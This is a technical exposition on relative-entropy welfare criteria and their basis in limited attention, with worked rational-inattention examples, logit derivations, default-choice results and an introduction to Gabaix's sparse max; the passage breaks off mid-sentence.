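# Limited Attention as a Foundation for Relative-Entropy Welfare Criteria

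## The decision problem, relative entropy and the reference distribution

In economics and decision theory, a relative-entropy criterion ranks the ways a person might choose. It assigns each one a value equal to its expected utility minus a penalty that grows with its distance from a starting point, the reference distribution. This distance is measured by relative entropy, a quantity from information theory. Economists who use the formula as a welfare criterion also treat its value as a measure of how well off the person is.

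Ordinary expected-utility theory has no such penalty, so adding one requires a justification, and limited attention is a possible one. A person cannot study everything relevant to a choice, and whatever she does learn takes time or effort. Under certain assumptions, the penalty for that time or effort takes the form of a relative entropy.

Herbert Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed a model of choice by organisms of limited computational ability. The 1955 version opens by questioning the well-informed, endlessly calculating "economic man". Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication supplied a measure of information. Christopher Sims combined the two, first in a 1998 paper with an appendix defending Shannon's measure as a model of inattention, then in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), where a person's actions can depend on what she observes only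 through a channel of finite capacity. The approach has been called rational inattention since then. Xavier Gabaix proposed a different approach in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014), whose "sparse max" describes a person who optimises within a simplified model of the world. He compared the two approaches in a handbook chapter, *Behavioral inattention* (2019).

### The decision problem

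A person must choose an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $\omega$, and her utility is $u(a,\omega)$. She starts with a prior $\mu$, which gives each state a probability. She may then observe a signal, whose probability varies with the state, and use Bayes' rule to update her prior to a posterior belief. An information structure gives the probability of each signal in each state. One can also describe it as a distribution over posteriors whose average is the prior.

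Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), split the problem into two stages. The person first chooses an information structure and incurs its information cost, then sees a signal and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under her posterior. She may choose any kind of signal. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, in *Rational Inattention* (2021), regard this freedom as the main difference from older models of information acquisition, which usually allow only one form of signal.

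In a small example, there are two states, with prior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and two actions. The payoff is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without information, a person takes action 1 and has an expected payoff of 0.7. Learning the state raises this to 1, so information is worth at most 0.3 in this example.

Now suppose she uses an imperfect signal. It points to action 1 with probability 27/28 (about 0.964) in state 1 and, wrongly, with probability 0.25 in state 2. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior gives the joint probabilities.

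| | Signal 1, action 1 | Signal 2, action 2 | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.675 | 0.025 | 0.7 |
| State 2 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.3 |
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

After signal 1 her posterior on state 1 is 0.675/0.75 = 0.9, and after signal 2 it is 0.025/0.25 = 0.1. The two posteriors average to the prior, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. She now matches the state with probability 0.9.

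The table has one column for each signal and its action together because, as Matějka and McKay prove for their cost function, an optimal structure never has two signals that lead to the same action. A second signal for the same action would add to her information cost by making a distinction she does not use. We can therefore drop the signals and describe her whole strategy by the probability $P(a\mid\omega)$ of each action in each state.

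### Entropy and relative entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. One bit, the information in a fair coin toss, is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The prior in the example has entropy −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611. With two states, entropy ranges from zero when the state is known to 0.693 when both are equally likely. After either signal in the table, the entropy of her beliefs is 0.325.

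Relative entropy compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. For the posterior (0.9, 0.1) and the prior (0.7, 0.3), it is 0.9 ln(9/7) + 0.1 ln(1/3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116.

Swapping the two distributions changes the answer to 0.7 ln(7/9) + 0.3 ln 3 = 0.154. The formula weights the log ratios by whichever distribution comes first, so an outcome counts heavily only if that distribution makes it likely. The asymmetry is most extreme when one distribution is certain. Moving from (0.7, 0.3) to complete confidence in state 1 has a relative entropy of ln(1/0.7) = 0.357, but the reverse move has infinite relative entropy because complete confidence in state 1 gives state 2 no probability. A modeller who gives an outcome zero probability in the reference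 distribution therefore makes it unreachable at any finite price.

With $n$ outcomes, the entropy $H(p)$ equals $\ln n$ minus the relative entropy of $p$ from the uniform distribution. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, stresses this dependence on a base distribution, and it causes problems when the state is a continuous quantity such as a price. A variable spread evenly between $b$ and $c$ has entropy $\ln(c-b)$, as Gabaix notes. This value can be negative, and it changes if one measures in pence instead of pounds. The expected reduction in entropy from observing a signal has neither problem, and rational inattention bases its cost on that reduction.

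### Mutual information, computed three ways

Mutual information is the average relative entropy between beliefs after a signal and beliefs before it. In the example, signal 1 moves her belief by 0.116 and signal 2, which overturns what she thought, moves it by 0.1 ln(1/7) + 0.9 ln 3 = 0.794. Weighting by how often each signal arrives,

$$0.75 \times 0.116 + 0.25 \times 0.794 = 0.286 \text{ nats},$$

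or about 0.41 bits. It is also the fall in her entropy, from 0.611 to 0.325. Much of the literature starts from this version; *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022), for instance, writes the cost as an average, over posteriors, of their relative entropy from the prior.

The second calculation uses choice probabilities instead of beliefs. Overall, she takes action 1 with probability 0.75 and action 2 with probability 0.25. In state 1 her choice probabilities are (0.964, 0.036), and their relative entropy from the overall ones is 0.173. In state 2 they are (0.25, 0.75), and the relative entropy is 0.549. The prior-weighted average is 0.7 × 0.173 + 0.3 × 0.549, which is again 0.286. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) expresses the same quantity as the entropy of the overall choice probabilities minus the average entropy of the state-by-state ones.

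The third compares the four joint probabilities in the table with what they would be if action and state were independent: 0.525, 0.175, 0.225 and 0.075. The relative entropy of the actual joint distribution from this product of its marginals (the row and column totals) is again 0.286. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) defines mutual information this way.

Bayes' rule explains the agreement. Write $\mu(\omega\mid a)$ for the posterior after the signal that leads to action $a$, and $P(a)$ for the overall probability of that action. Then

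$$\frac{\mu(\omega\mid a)}{\mu(\omega)} = \frac{P(a\mid\omega)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(a,\omega)}{\mu(\omega)\,P(a)}.$$

All three calculations average the logarithm of this ratio over the same joint distribution. The first groups the terms by signal before averaging, the second groups them by state, and the third does not group them. In the example, the four ratios 9/7, 1/7, 1/3 and 3 appear in all three.

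The same attention cost can be described with two different reference distributions. In terms of beliefs, the reference is the prior over states, and the decision maker incurs the cost by moving her beliefs away from it. In terms of behaviour, the reference is the overall frequency with which she takes each action, and she incurs the cost by making her action depend on the state. In this literature, "relative to the reference distribution" can refer to either one, so it helps to check which is meant.

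### The criterion and what would justify it

The relative-entropy criterion, in general form, is

$$\max_p\; \sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \kappa\, D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $U(x)$ is the utility of outcome $x$, $q$ is the reference distribution and $\kappa$ is the attention cost, the price of one unit of information in units of utility. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes this price as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information she acquires. Gabaix writes it $\kappa$, Matějka and McKay write $\lambda$, and others use its inverse. If one counts in nats, a bit costs 0.693$\kappa$. The best $p$ is a logit formula, in which $q$ is reweighted towards outcomes with high utility.

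Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, read $x$ as an action and $q$ as an initial default policy. The outcomes can also be states, in which case $p$ is a belief. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, studies a relative-entropy penalty on beliefs. There the decision maker adds the penalty and minimises over $p$ because she fears that her probability model is wrong, so the psychology differs even though the mathematics is nearly the same.

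How does the criterion, which has a single $p$ and a single $q$, relate to mutual information? Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, puts the link this way: facing one fixed state, an agent pays the relative entropy of her choice probabilities from her default; facing many, she pays the mutual information between state and action, and her default becomes her own overall choice probabilities. An identity shows what is special about that default. For any fixed $q$ over actions,

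$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\, D\big(P(\cdot\mid\omega)\,\|\,q\big) \;=\; I \;+\; D\big(P(\cdot)\,\|\,q\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The last term is zero only if $q$ equals her overall choice probabilities, so every other default makes the same behaviour look more expensive. With a uniform default the strategy in the table would cost 0.417 nats instead of 0.286. A modeller who writes down the criterion with a fixed $q$ is charging for something beyond the information in the signal, and has to say what.

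A microfoundation derives the formula from assumptions about what a person wants and what constrains her. For this criterion, it has to justify having a penalty, the penalty's relative-entropy form, and the particular reference distribution.

The penalty is the easiest part to defend, but the defence is limited to information that is freely available and that people nevertheless fail to use. Sims separates the limits of a person's own information processing, which his theory is about, from the cost of "wiring", such as a newspaper subscription or an internet connection, and from the cost of investigation, such as a survey or a clinical trial. In the example, a person who uses the imperfect signal gains 0.2 in expected payoff over acting on the prior and incurs a penalty of 0.286$\kappa$, so using the signal is worthwhile if $\kappa$ is below about 0.70. The calculation is the same whether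 $\kappa$ stands for mental effort or a laboratory's fee, but whether the model applies depends heavily on which it is.

The entropy form is harder to justify. Matějka and McKay offer a reason for it. If a person learns by asking yes-or-no questions of her choice, and each takes the same amount of attention, then the attention she expects to use is proportional to the fall in entropy. Gabaix objects that entropy measures the difficulty of communicating an answer, not of finding it. The thousandth binary digit of √17 carries one bit, the same as a coin toss, but working it out is harder than looking at a coin. Sims concedes something similar about investigation. A drug trial, a focus group and a step outside to check for rain may each yield one bit if the odds were even beforehand, but he does not think it helps to treat them as bits from a common budget. Entropy therefore looks most plausible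 where the answers already exist and the person can choose what form her questions take.

The criterion depends on the reference distribution more than its compact notation suggests. Suppose the decision maker knows that the state is 1 and takes action 1 with probability 0.9, and let $\kappa$ be 0.5. If $q$ is uniform, the criterion is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.716. If $q$ is (0.7, 0.3), it is 0.842. Her behaviour and payoff are the same in both cases, and only the analyst's choice of $q$ differs.

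Worse, a free $q$ can make almost any behaviour optimal. If choice probabilities $p$ give every action some chance, they are exactly optimal when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)e^{-U(x)/\kappa}$. For example, a person who knows that the state is 1 and still takes the wrong action 80% of the time satisfies the criterion at $\kappa = 0.5$ if her reference distribution puts about 3% on the right one. Rational inattention prevents this by tying $q$ to her own overall choice probabilities, which depend on the prior and on the payoffs in every state. In Gabaix's framework, the default is a value of each variable instead of a distribution over actions. It is the value that comes to mind without thinking, typically the variable's average, though he allows a shopper to think of $10 when the average price is $10.85.

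## Deriving the penalty from costly choice and costly attention

A relative-entropy penalty with a free reference distribution can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so a derivation must explain the reference as well as the penalty. Gabaix's handbook chapter first treats the reference as a fixed default, the distribution over actions that a person follows when she makes no effort, and derives how far she departs from it. It then lets her choose the default.

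### A fixed default

Suppose the actions $i = 1,\dots,n$ pay $v_i$, and the person's default probabilities are $q_i$. She picks new probabilities $p_i(v)$, which may depend on the payoffs, to maximise

$$E\Big[\sum_i p_i(v)\,v_i\Big] - \kappa\, E\big[D(p(v)\,\|\,q)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the possible payoffs. Since $q$ does not change with $v$, the problem splits into a separate one for each $v$, with Lagrangian

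$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i v_i - \kappa\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \eta\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $v_i - \kappa\big(1+\ln(p_i/q_i)\big) - \eta = 0$. Hence $p_i$ equals $q_i e^{v_i/\kappa}$ times a constant that is the same for every action, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the constant:

$$p_i^* = \frac{q_i\,e^{v_i/\kappa}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j q_j\,e^{v_j/\kappa}.$$

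To find what the solution is worth, note that $\kappa\ln(p_i^*/q_i) = v_i - \kappa\ln Z$. Averaging over $p^*$, the penalty equals the expected payoff minus $\kappa\ln Z$, so the payoff cancels from the objective and leaves

$$\kappa\ln\sum_i q_i\,e^{v_i/\kappa}.$$

A first-order condition alone does not rule out a better solution elsewhere. Hashidate proves the same formula for a cautious decision maker, who minimises, and with the signs reversed the proof covers this case too. For every distribution $p$,

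$$\sum_i p_i v_i - \kappa D(p\,\|\,q) = \kappa\ln Z - \kappa D(p\,\|\,p^*),$$

which one can check by substituting $p^*$. So $p^*$ is the unique best choice, and any other $p$ falls short by exactly $\kappa$ times its relative entropy from $p^*$.

The odds between two actions are their default odds multiplied by $e^{(v_i - v_j)/\kappa}$, so a payoff advantage of $\kappa$ multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the default was. As $\kappa$ falls towards zero, she almost always takes the best action that has positive probability under her default, and the value approaches that action's payoff. As $\kappa$ grows, her choice probabilities approach the default, and the value approaches the default's average payoff.

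In the two-state example, let $\kappa = 0.5$, so that $e^{1/\kappa} = e^2 = 7.389$, and let the default be 50–50. In either state, the decision maker takes the matching action with probability 7.389/8.389 = 0.881. The value is 0.5 ln(8.389/2) = 0.717. Matching 90% of the time in both states would lower it by less than 0.001.

This calculation did not use the prior of 0.7 and 0.3. With a fixed default, she behaves the same way in state 2 whether that state is common or very rare. The criterion also heavily penalizes a policy that needs no information. Always taking action 1 yields 0.7 on average, but its relative entropy from a 50–50 default is ln 2, so the penalty is 0.347 and the net value is 0.353.

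### Control costs

Game theorists derived much the same formula by modelling players' mistakes. Stahl (1990), in *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria*, assumed that players make errors, from trembles or from noise in communication, and can influence the distribution of those errors at a cost of $\gamma$ per unit of entropy reduction. A player who makes no effort plays every strategy with equal probability. The entropy reduction from that starting point is the relative entropy from the uniform distribution, so $\gamma$ corresponds to $\kappa$ and the default is uniform. The cost applies only to the errors, which have weight $\varepsilon$ in the player's overall behaviour. Stahl studied the limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, which selects some Nash equilibria and rules out others. At least one equilibrium always survives, and all that do are "trembling-hand perfect", meaning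 that they withstand small mistakes.

Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, moved the idea from games to individual choice. Their decision maker must make an effort to avoid mistakes when she carries out whatever she wants to do, and they subtract the disutility of that effort from her utility. They then characterise one disutility function by axioms, and it yields the multinomial logit formula,

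$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\kappa}},$$

as a special case. This is the fixed-default solution with uniform $q$.

Economists usually derive logit from random utility instead. In the version Gabaix reviews, the person sees each payoff with an independent error drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) and takes the action that looks best. This gives the same choice probabilities as the control-cost model but different welfare. Suppose all $n$ actions pay the same amount $v$. The control-cost value with a uniform default is $v$. If the analyst instead treats the errors as real differences in taste, the usual welfare measure, $\kappa\ln\sum_i e^{v_i/\kappa}$, equals $v + \kappa\ln n$, because each additional action is another draw from which to pick the best. At $\kappa = 0.5$, going from two identical actions to four adds 0.347 to this measure.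 Mattsson and Weibull stress that their approach, unlike random utility, normalises the achieved utility for the number of alternatives.

Both control-cost models take the default as given, and neither requires it to be uniform. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), which counts Mattsson and Weibull among its precursors, allows any prior distribution over actions. This brings back the original difficulty of deciding which distribution is right. The models also concern execution, since the person steers her behaviour towards payoffs that she in effect already knows. Matějka and McKay distinguish their own contribution on this point, presenting it as the problem of someone who has to acquire information about the payoffs before choosing.

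### Letting her choose the default

Payoffs now depend on the unknown state again, and her strategy is the set of probabilities $P(a\mid\omega)$, with overall probabilities $P(a) = \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)P(a\mid\omega)$. The identity that splits her average relative entropy from a default $q$ into mutual information and a remainder shows which default makes a given strategy cheapest. To prove it, multiply and divide by $P(a)$ inside the logarithm:

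$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\sum_a P(a\mid\omega)\ln\frac{P(a\mid\omega)}{q(a)} = \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\sum_a P(a\mid\omega)\ln\frac{P(a\mid\omega)}{P(a)} + \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The last term comes out so simply because $\ln(P(a)/q(a))$ does not depend on the state, so averaging over states turns $P(a\mid\omega)$ into $P(a)$. The first term on the right is the mutual information $I$, and the last, $D(P(\cdot)\,\|\,q)$, vanishes only at $q = P(\cdot)$. Therefore

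$$I = \min_q \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid\omega)\,\|\,q\big),$$

and her own overall choice probabilities are the only minimiser.

*The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) lists this result as a standard fact of information theory, citing a 2011 textbook by Gray. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same result by calling the overall choice probabilities the "most economic" prior.

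The person with the 50–50 default matched the state 88.1% of the time in both states, so she took action 1 with overall probability 0.652. Her average relative entropy from 50–50 is 0.328 nats, of which 0.281 is mutual information and the other 0.047 is the relative entropy of (0.652, 0.348) from 50–50. Measuring her departures from (0.652, 0.348) instead removes the 0.047 and raises the value of the same behaviour from 0.717 to 0.740.

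She can do better still by adjusting her behaviour to the new default. Because the penalty enters with a minus sign, minimising it over $q$ means maximising the objective over $q$, and two maximisations can go in either order:

$$\max_P\big\{E[u] - \kappa I\big\} = \max_P\max_q\Big\{E[u] - \kappa\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)D\big(P(\cdot\mid\omega)\,\|\,q\big)\Big\} = \max_q\; \kappa\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\ln\sum_a q(a)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}.$$

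The last equality uses the fixed-default result in each state separately. On the left is the problem of rational inattention. On the right is a problem with a single unknown, the default, and its value is $\kappa$ times the expected logarithm of the sum $Z$ from the fixed-default formula. At the optimum, $q$ must equal the overall choice probabilities, since otherwise replacing it with them would lower the penalty at no cost in payoff. Her choices then satisfy

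$$P(a\mid\omega) = \frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}}{\sum_{b}P(b)\,e^{u(b,\omega)/\kappa}}.$$

This is the central theorem of Matějka and McKay, who call the result a generalised multinomial logit. They prove it directly, by differentiating the objective with mutual information in it. Changing the choice probabilities in one state also changes $P(a)$, which appears in every other state, but the extra term this adds to the derivative cancels exactly. Her overall probabilities $P(a)$ already minimise the penalty, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on it, and she can treat the default as fixed when she adjusts her behaviour in any one state.

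They also derive a condition that identifies the right default. For every action that she takes with positive probability,

$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,\frac{e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,\omega)/\kappa}} = 1.$$

Multiplying both sides by $P(a)$ shows that the state-by-state probabilities must average to the overall probability. Some actions may get probability zero and drop out of her consideration set, and for those the left side can be below one.

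She chooses one default before she knows the state. If she could choose a different default for each state, she would put all its weight on the best action there and incur no penalty. Because one default has to serve every state, she incurs a penalty exactly to the extent that her action varies with the state, and it can vary only if she has information about the state. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) describes the resulting trade-off between actions tailored to particular observations and "abstract" actions that do reasonably well for many.

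So the reference distribution comes from the person's own optimal behaviour. Once an analyst has specified the prior, the payoffs and $\kappa$, the analyst cannot choose it to fit the data, except when there are ties, such as those that duplicate actions create. The person need not be aware of having a default, and the default need not be a habit or the pre-ticked box on a pension form. Such a box matters in this model only if it changes the person's prior or payoffs.

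The same logic applies to repeated choices. In *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016) model a person who keeps acquiring costly information about a changing state. They again find logit-like choices, biased towards an optimal default rule that does not depend on the realised state. They use this bias to study inertia and the tendency to stay with the status quo.

The argument still assumes that attention costs are proportional to mutual information. Matějka and McKay point out that if the total cost were some other increasing function of mutual information, the choice formula would still hold, with $\kappa$ replaced by the marginal cost at the optimum. In Sims's original version, where people have a fixed capacity, the shadow price of capacity replaces $\kappa$. With a constant $\kappa$, doubling all payoffs has the same effect on behaviour as halving $\kappa$,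 so a person learns more, whereas a person with a fixed capacity cannot learn more when the stakes rise. The reliance on entropy is much harder to relax, because the argument uses the logarithm at every step.

### Choices in the running example

With two actions, the condition on the default gives one equation for each action. In state 1 the denominator is $Z_1 = 7.389\,q_1 + q_2$, and in state 2 it is $Z_2 = q_1 + 7.389\,q_2$, so

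$$0.7\,\frac{7.389}{Z_1} + 0.3\,\frac{1}{Z_2} = 1, \qquad 0.7\,\frac{1}{Z_1} + 0.3\,\frac{7.389}{Z_2} = 1.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $0.7/Z_1 = 0.3/Z_2$, and both ratios equal 1/8.389. So $Z_1 = 5.872$ and $Z_2 = 2.517$, and the default is $q = (0.763, 0.237)$. The value is 0.5 × (0.7 ln 5.872 + 0.3 ln 2.517) = 0.758. She takes action 1 with probability 0.763 × 7.389/5.872 = 0.96 in state 1 and 0.763/2.517 = 0.30 in state 2.

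The default leans further towards action 1 than the prior does. She makes most of her mistakes in the rare state, where she chooses wrongly 30% of the time, compared with 4% in the common state. With the 50–50 default, she chose wrongly 12% of the time in both. Her overall success rate is 0.881 with either default, but only because the payoffs in this example are symmetric. The whole 0.041 difference in value therefore comes from the penalty, as relative entropy falls from 0.328 to 0.246 nats.

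The comparison changes with the price of attention.

| κ | Default weight on action 1 | Action 1 in state 1 | Action 1 in state 2 | Value, chosen default | Value, 50–50 default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.707 | 0.992 | 0.042 | 0.852 | 0.831 |
| 0.5 | 0.763 | 0.960 | 0.303 | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.974 | 0.836 | 0.702 | 0.620 |

When the attention cost $\kappa$ is low, she nearly always matches the state, so she takes action 1 about 70% of the time and the default is close to the prior. When $\kappa$ is high, she takes action 1 almost regardless of the state. As a result, her accuracy in state 1 first falls and then rises as $\kappa$ increases. At $\kappa = 1$, the 50–50 default gives a value of 0.620, which is below the 0.7 she could get by taking action 1 without looking. Limited attention alone cannot produce a value below 0.7, because she can always ignore the signal.

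A 50–50 default would be optimal if the two states were equally likely. Matějka and McKay prove more generally that if swapping the actions' labels leaves the prior unchanged, and the actions sometimes differ in payoff, then the optimal default is uniform and choices follow ordinary logit, whatever the prior's other features. This gives applied economists a justification for logit that does not depend on Gumbel errors, but it applies only when the person has no reason beforehand to favour one option over another.

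### Duplicates and changing menus

Gerard Debreu pointed out a flaw in logit in 1960. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. Ordinary logit predicts that the commuter will now take each bus and the train a third of the time, although a difference in colour should not reduce the train's share.

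A rationally inattentive commuter keeps taking the train half the time. Matějka and McKay define two actions as duplicates if the person knows beforehand that their payoffs are equal in every state, even if she doesn't know what the payoffs are. In the value formula, actions $a$ and $b$ that always pay the same contribute $(q(a) + q(b))\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}$ in every state, so only the sum of their default weights matters. Adding a copy therefore gives her nothing new to choose, and she can split the old probability between the two copies in any way.

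This is a practical advantage for a welfare criterion. In the running example at $\kappa = 0.5$, with a default spread evenly over the listed options, listing action 1 twice moves the default to (2/3, 1/3) and raises the value from 0.717 to 0.752. Listing action 2 twice instead lowers the value to 0.648. Neither change affects her situation. With the chosen default, the value is 0.758 on all three lists. An analyst with a fixed default could avoid the problem by splitting one share between the two copies, but would first have to decide which options count as copies.

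Duplicates also mean that the optimal default need not be unique, since she can shift weight between copies without lowering her net payoff. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) describes the joint problem of choosing behaviour and default as having a unique solution, which is right except for ties like this. Matějka and McKay note that when several solutions exist, she can always drop at least one action from the menu without loss.

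A weaker form of the result for exact copies holds for similar options. Suppose the train always pays 1/2 and each bus pays 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with even odds. If the buses are always equally fast, she takes a bus half the time. If one is fast exactly when the other is slow, she never takes the train, because one of the buses always pays more than the train and she only has to find out which. Matějka and McKay prove that moving probability towards states where two options pay the same reduces the combined probability of choosing them.

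More surprisingly, adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which is impossible under random utility. Let state 1 have probability 0.75 and $\kappa$ be 0.5. Action 1 yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and action 2 yields 1/2 in both. With only these two on the menu, she learns nothing and always takes action 2. Now add action 3, which yields 2 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. Learning about the state becomes worthwhile because action 3 is the best choice in state 1 and the worst in state 2, and when she suspects state 2 she takes action 1. Overall, she takes action 1 about 25% of the time and never takes action 2, so the default changes with the menu.

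These differences show up only when the menu or the prior changes. Within a single decision problem, the formula is the same whether someone fixed the default or she chose it, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from choice probabilities alone. Matějka and McKay show that, with at least three actions in use, the formula is equivalent to two weakened versions of Luce's axiom of independence from irrelevant alternatives. Under the first, if each of two actions has the same consequence in one state as in another, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both states. Under the second, if two actions share a consequence, the ratio does not depend on what that consequence is. The choices of a person with an arbitrary fixed default satisfy both. Steiner and colleagues likewise report that, for repeated choices, their model fits choice data exactly as well as dynamic logit does but predicts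 different responses to a change in circumstances.

### A default that the market supplies

A fixed default can still be legitimate if it corresponds to something real, and *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) proposes a candidate. A shopper for health insurance knows which kinds of contract are on sale, and how many of each, but not which label belongs to which kind. If she picks a label at random, she gets kind $a$ with probability $\phi(a)$, its share of the contracts on sale. Choosing better than randomly takes information even when she knows her own health risk perfectly, and the amount she needs is the relative entropy of her choices from $\phi$.

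Engh argues that the standard model misses part of this cost. Suppose there are two contracts, one with high coverage and one with low, in an unknown order, and the shopper is equally likely to be at high or low risk. She wants high coverage if her risk is high and low coverage otherwise. If she knows her risk, she needs to learn only the order. If she knows neither her risk nor the order, she needs to learn only which contract suits her. Each is a single yes-or-no question, and the mutual information between her choice and everything she is unsure about is the same in both cases, so the model predicts the same behaviour. But in the second case, once she sees what she has bought, she has also learned something about her health, and the standard cost leaves this out.

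Engh therefore charges for two amounts of information, with weights $w$ and $1-w$. With $a$ now standing for the kind of contract she ends up with, the identity for mutual information simplifies the total:

$$\kappa\Big[w\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)D\big(P(\cdot\mid\omega)\,\|\,\phi\big) + (1-w)\,I\Big] = \kappa\Big[I + w\,D\big(P(\cdot)\,\|\,\phi\big)\Big].$$

At $w = 1$ this is the fixed default, and at $w = 0$ it is the chosen one. In between, the optimal choice probabilities are proportional to $\phi(a)^w P(a)^{1-w}e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}$. The extra term $D(P(\cdot)\,\|\,\phi)$ represents the effort of finding the kinds she wants among the ones that happen to be common. In the running example, with $w = 0.5$ and $\phi$ at 50–50, she takes action 1 with probability 0.92 in state 1 and 0.17 in state 2. The value is 0.732, compared with 0.717 at $w = 1$ and 0.758 at $w = 0$.

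For $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, Engh proves that the solution is unique and gives positive probability to every kind on sale. The marginal cost of making a bad contract less likely grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so some people buy dominated contracts, and more of them do when such contracts are common. With the chosen default, a person never takes an action that is worse than another in every state, which is hard to reconcile with people buying such plans. Engh's model has an extra free parameter, $w$, and assumes that the two costs are additive. It is still testable, because when a new product enters, the relative change in the probabilities of any two existing kinds must be the same in every state, and one can check this without knowing $\phi$.

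### Continuous choices and optimal transport

Matějka and McKay's theorem covers a finite list of actions, while many economic choices, such as a price or a savings rate, are continuous. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) extends the result using optimal transport, the mathematics of pairing two populations. The simplest version pairs a distribution of workers with a distribution of jobs to maximize total surplus. The entropic version subtracts from the surplus the relative entropy of the pairing with respect to a random one. Its solution is called a Schrödinger bridge, after a problem Erwin Schrödinger studied in 1931.

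Rational inattention is the same problem with states on one side and actions on the other, except that the distribution of actions is not fixed in advance. Engh therefore splits it into an inner problem, which finds the best way to match actions to states given a distribution $\nu$ over actions, and an outer problem, which chooses $\nu$.

For each $\nu$ the inner problem has exactly one solution. It weights each action $a$ and state $\omega$, relative to pairing actions and states at random, by $e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa - A(a) - B(\omega)}$, where $A(a)$ and $B(\omega)$ are Lagrange multipliers. With finitely many actions, $A(a)$ measures how much the decision maker would gain by shifting a little probability towards action $a$. At the best $\nu$ no such shift helps, so, once the multipliers are suitably scaled, $A$ is zero for the actions she uses and never positive for the others. Then $B(\omega)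 = \ln\int e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}d\nu(a)$, the logarithm of the denominator in the choice formula, and the weighted logit follows.

For the outer problem, Engh compares the value $V(\nu)$ of the inner problem with

$$f(\nu) = \int \ln\Big(\int e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}\,d\nu(a)\Big)\,d\mu(\omega),$$

the continuous counterpart of the expected-log formula. Engh proves that $f$ is never below $V$, that the two agree at the optimum, and that any $\nu$ that maximises $f$ also solves the original problem. This helps because $f$ is concave and much easier to work with. A maximum exists if the set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, for a range of prices) and payoffs are upper semicontinuous, so that the payoff at any action is at least as high as the payoffs of nearby actions in the limit.

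The fixed-default problem gives $f$ the clear economic interpretation that Engh says it lacks. $\kappa f(\nu)$ is the value to a person whose default is $\nu$ and who may depart from it but incurs a penalty for doing so. $\kappa V(\nu)$ is the value to a person who must take each action with exactly the overall frequency $\nu$. The freedom to depart can only help, so $f$ is at least as large as $V$. In the running example at 50–50, the person with the default gets 0.717. The person with the required frequencies gets 0.669, because she has to take action 2 half the time although it is right only 30% of the time. At (0.763, 0.237) both get 0.758, because those are the overall frequencies either would choose anyway.

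Engh concludes that a modeller may replace a continuous set of actions with a fine grid. The extension does not make the default unique. If two distributions are optimal, so is any mixture of them, and they all produce the same $B(\omega)$ in almost every state.

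## Deriving attention from Gabaix's sparsity model, and where it agrees with the entropy penalty

Deriving a relative-entropy penalty from mutual information assumes that a person learns through noisy signals she chooses. In Gabaix's sparse max, she could look up every fact relevant to her choice, but she uses a simplified model of the world that leaves most of them out. Sparse max involves no noise or entropy. If the relative-entropy criterion follows from limited attention in general, it should also follow from sparse max.

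### The sparse max, step by step

Suppose that the best action depends on several variables, such as the price of a car, the price of petrol and the interest rate. Each variable $x_i$ has a default value $x_i^d$ and an attention weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the person perceives

$$x_i^s = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,x_i^d.$$

If the default price is $10, the true price is $14 and her weight is 0.75, she perceives $13. She then takes the action that would be best if the perceived values were true.

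Attention to variable $i$ costs her $\kappa m_i^\alpha$. Full attention to one variable costs $\kappa$ whatever the exponent, so $\kappa$ is now the price of attending fully to a variable, not the price of a nat. When $\alpha = 0$, she incurs the whole of $\kappa$ for any weight above zero. Ideally she would choose the weights that solve

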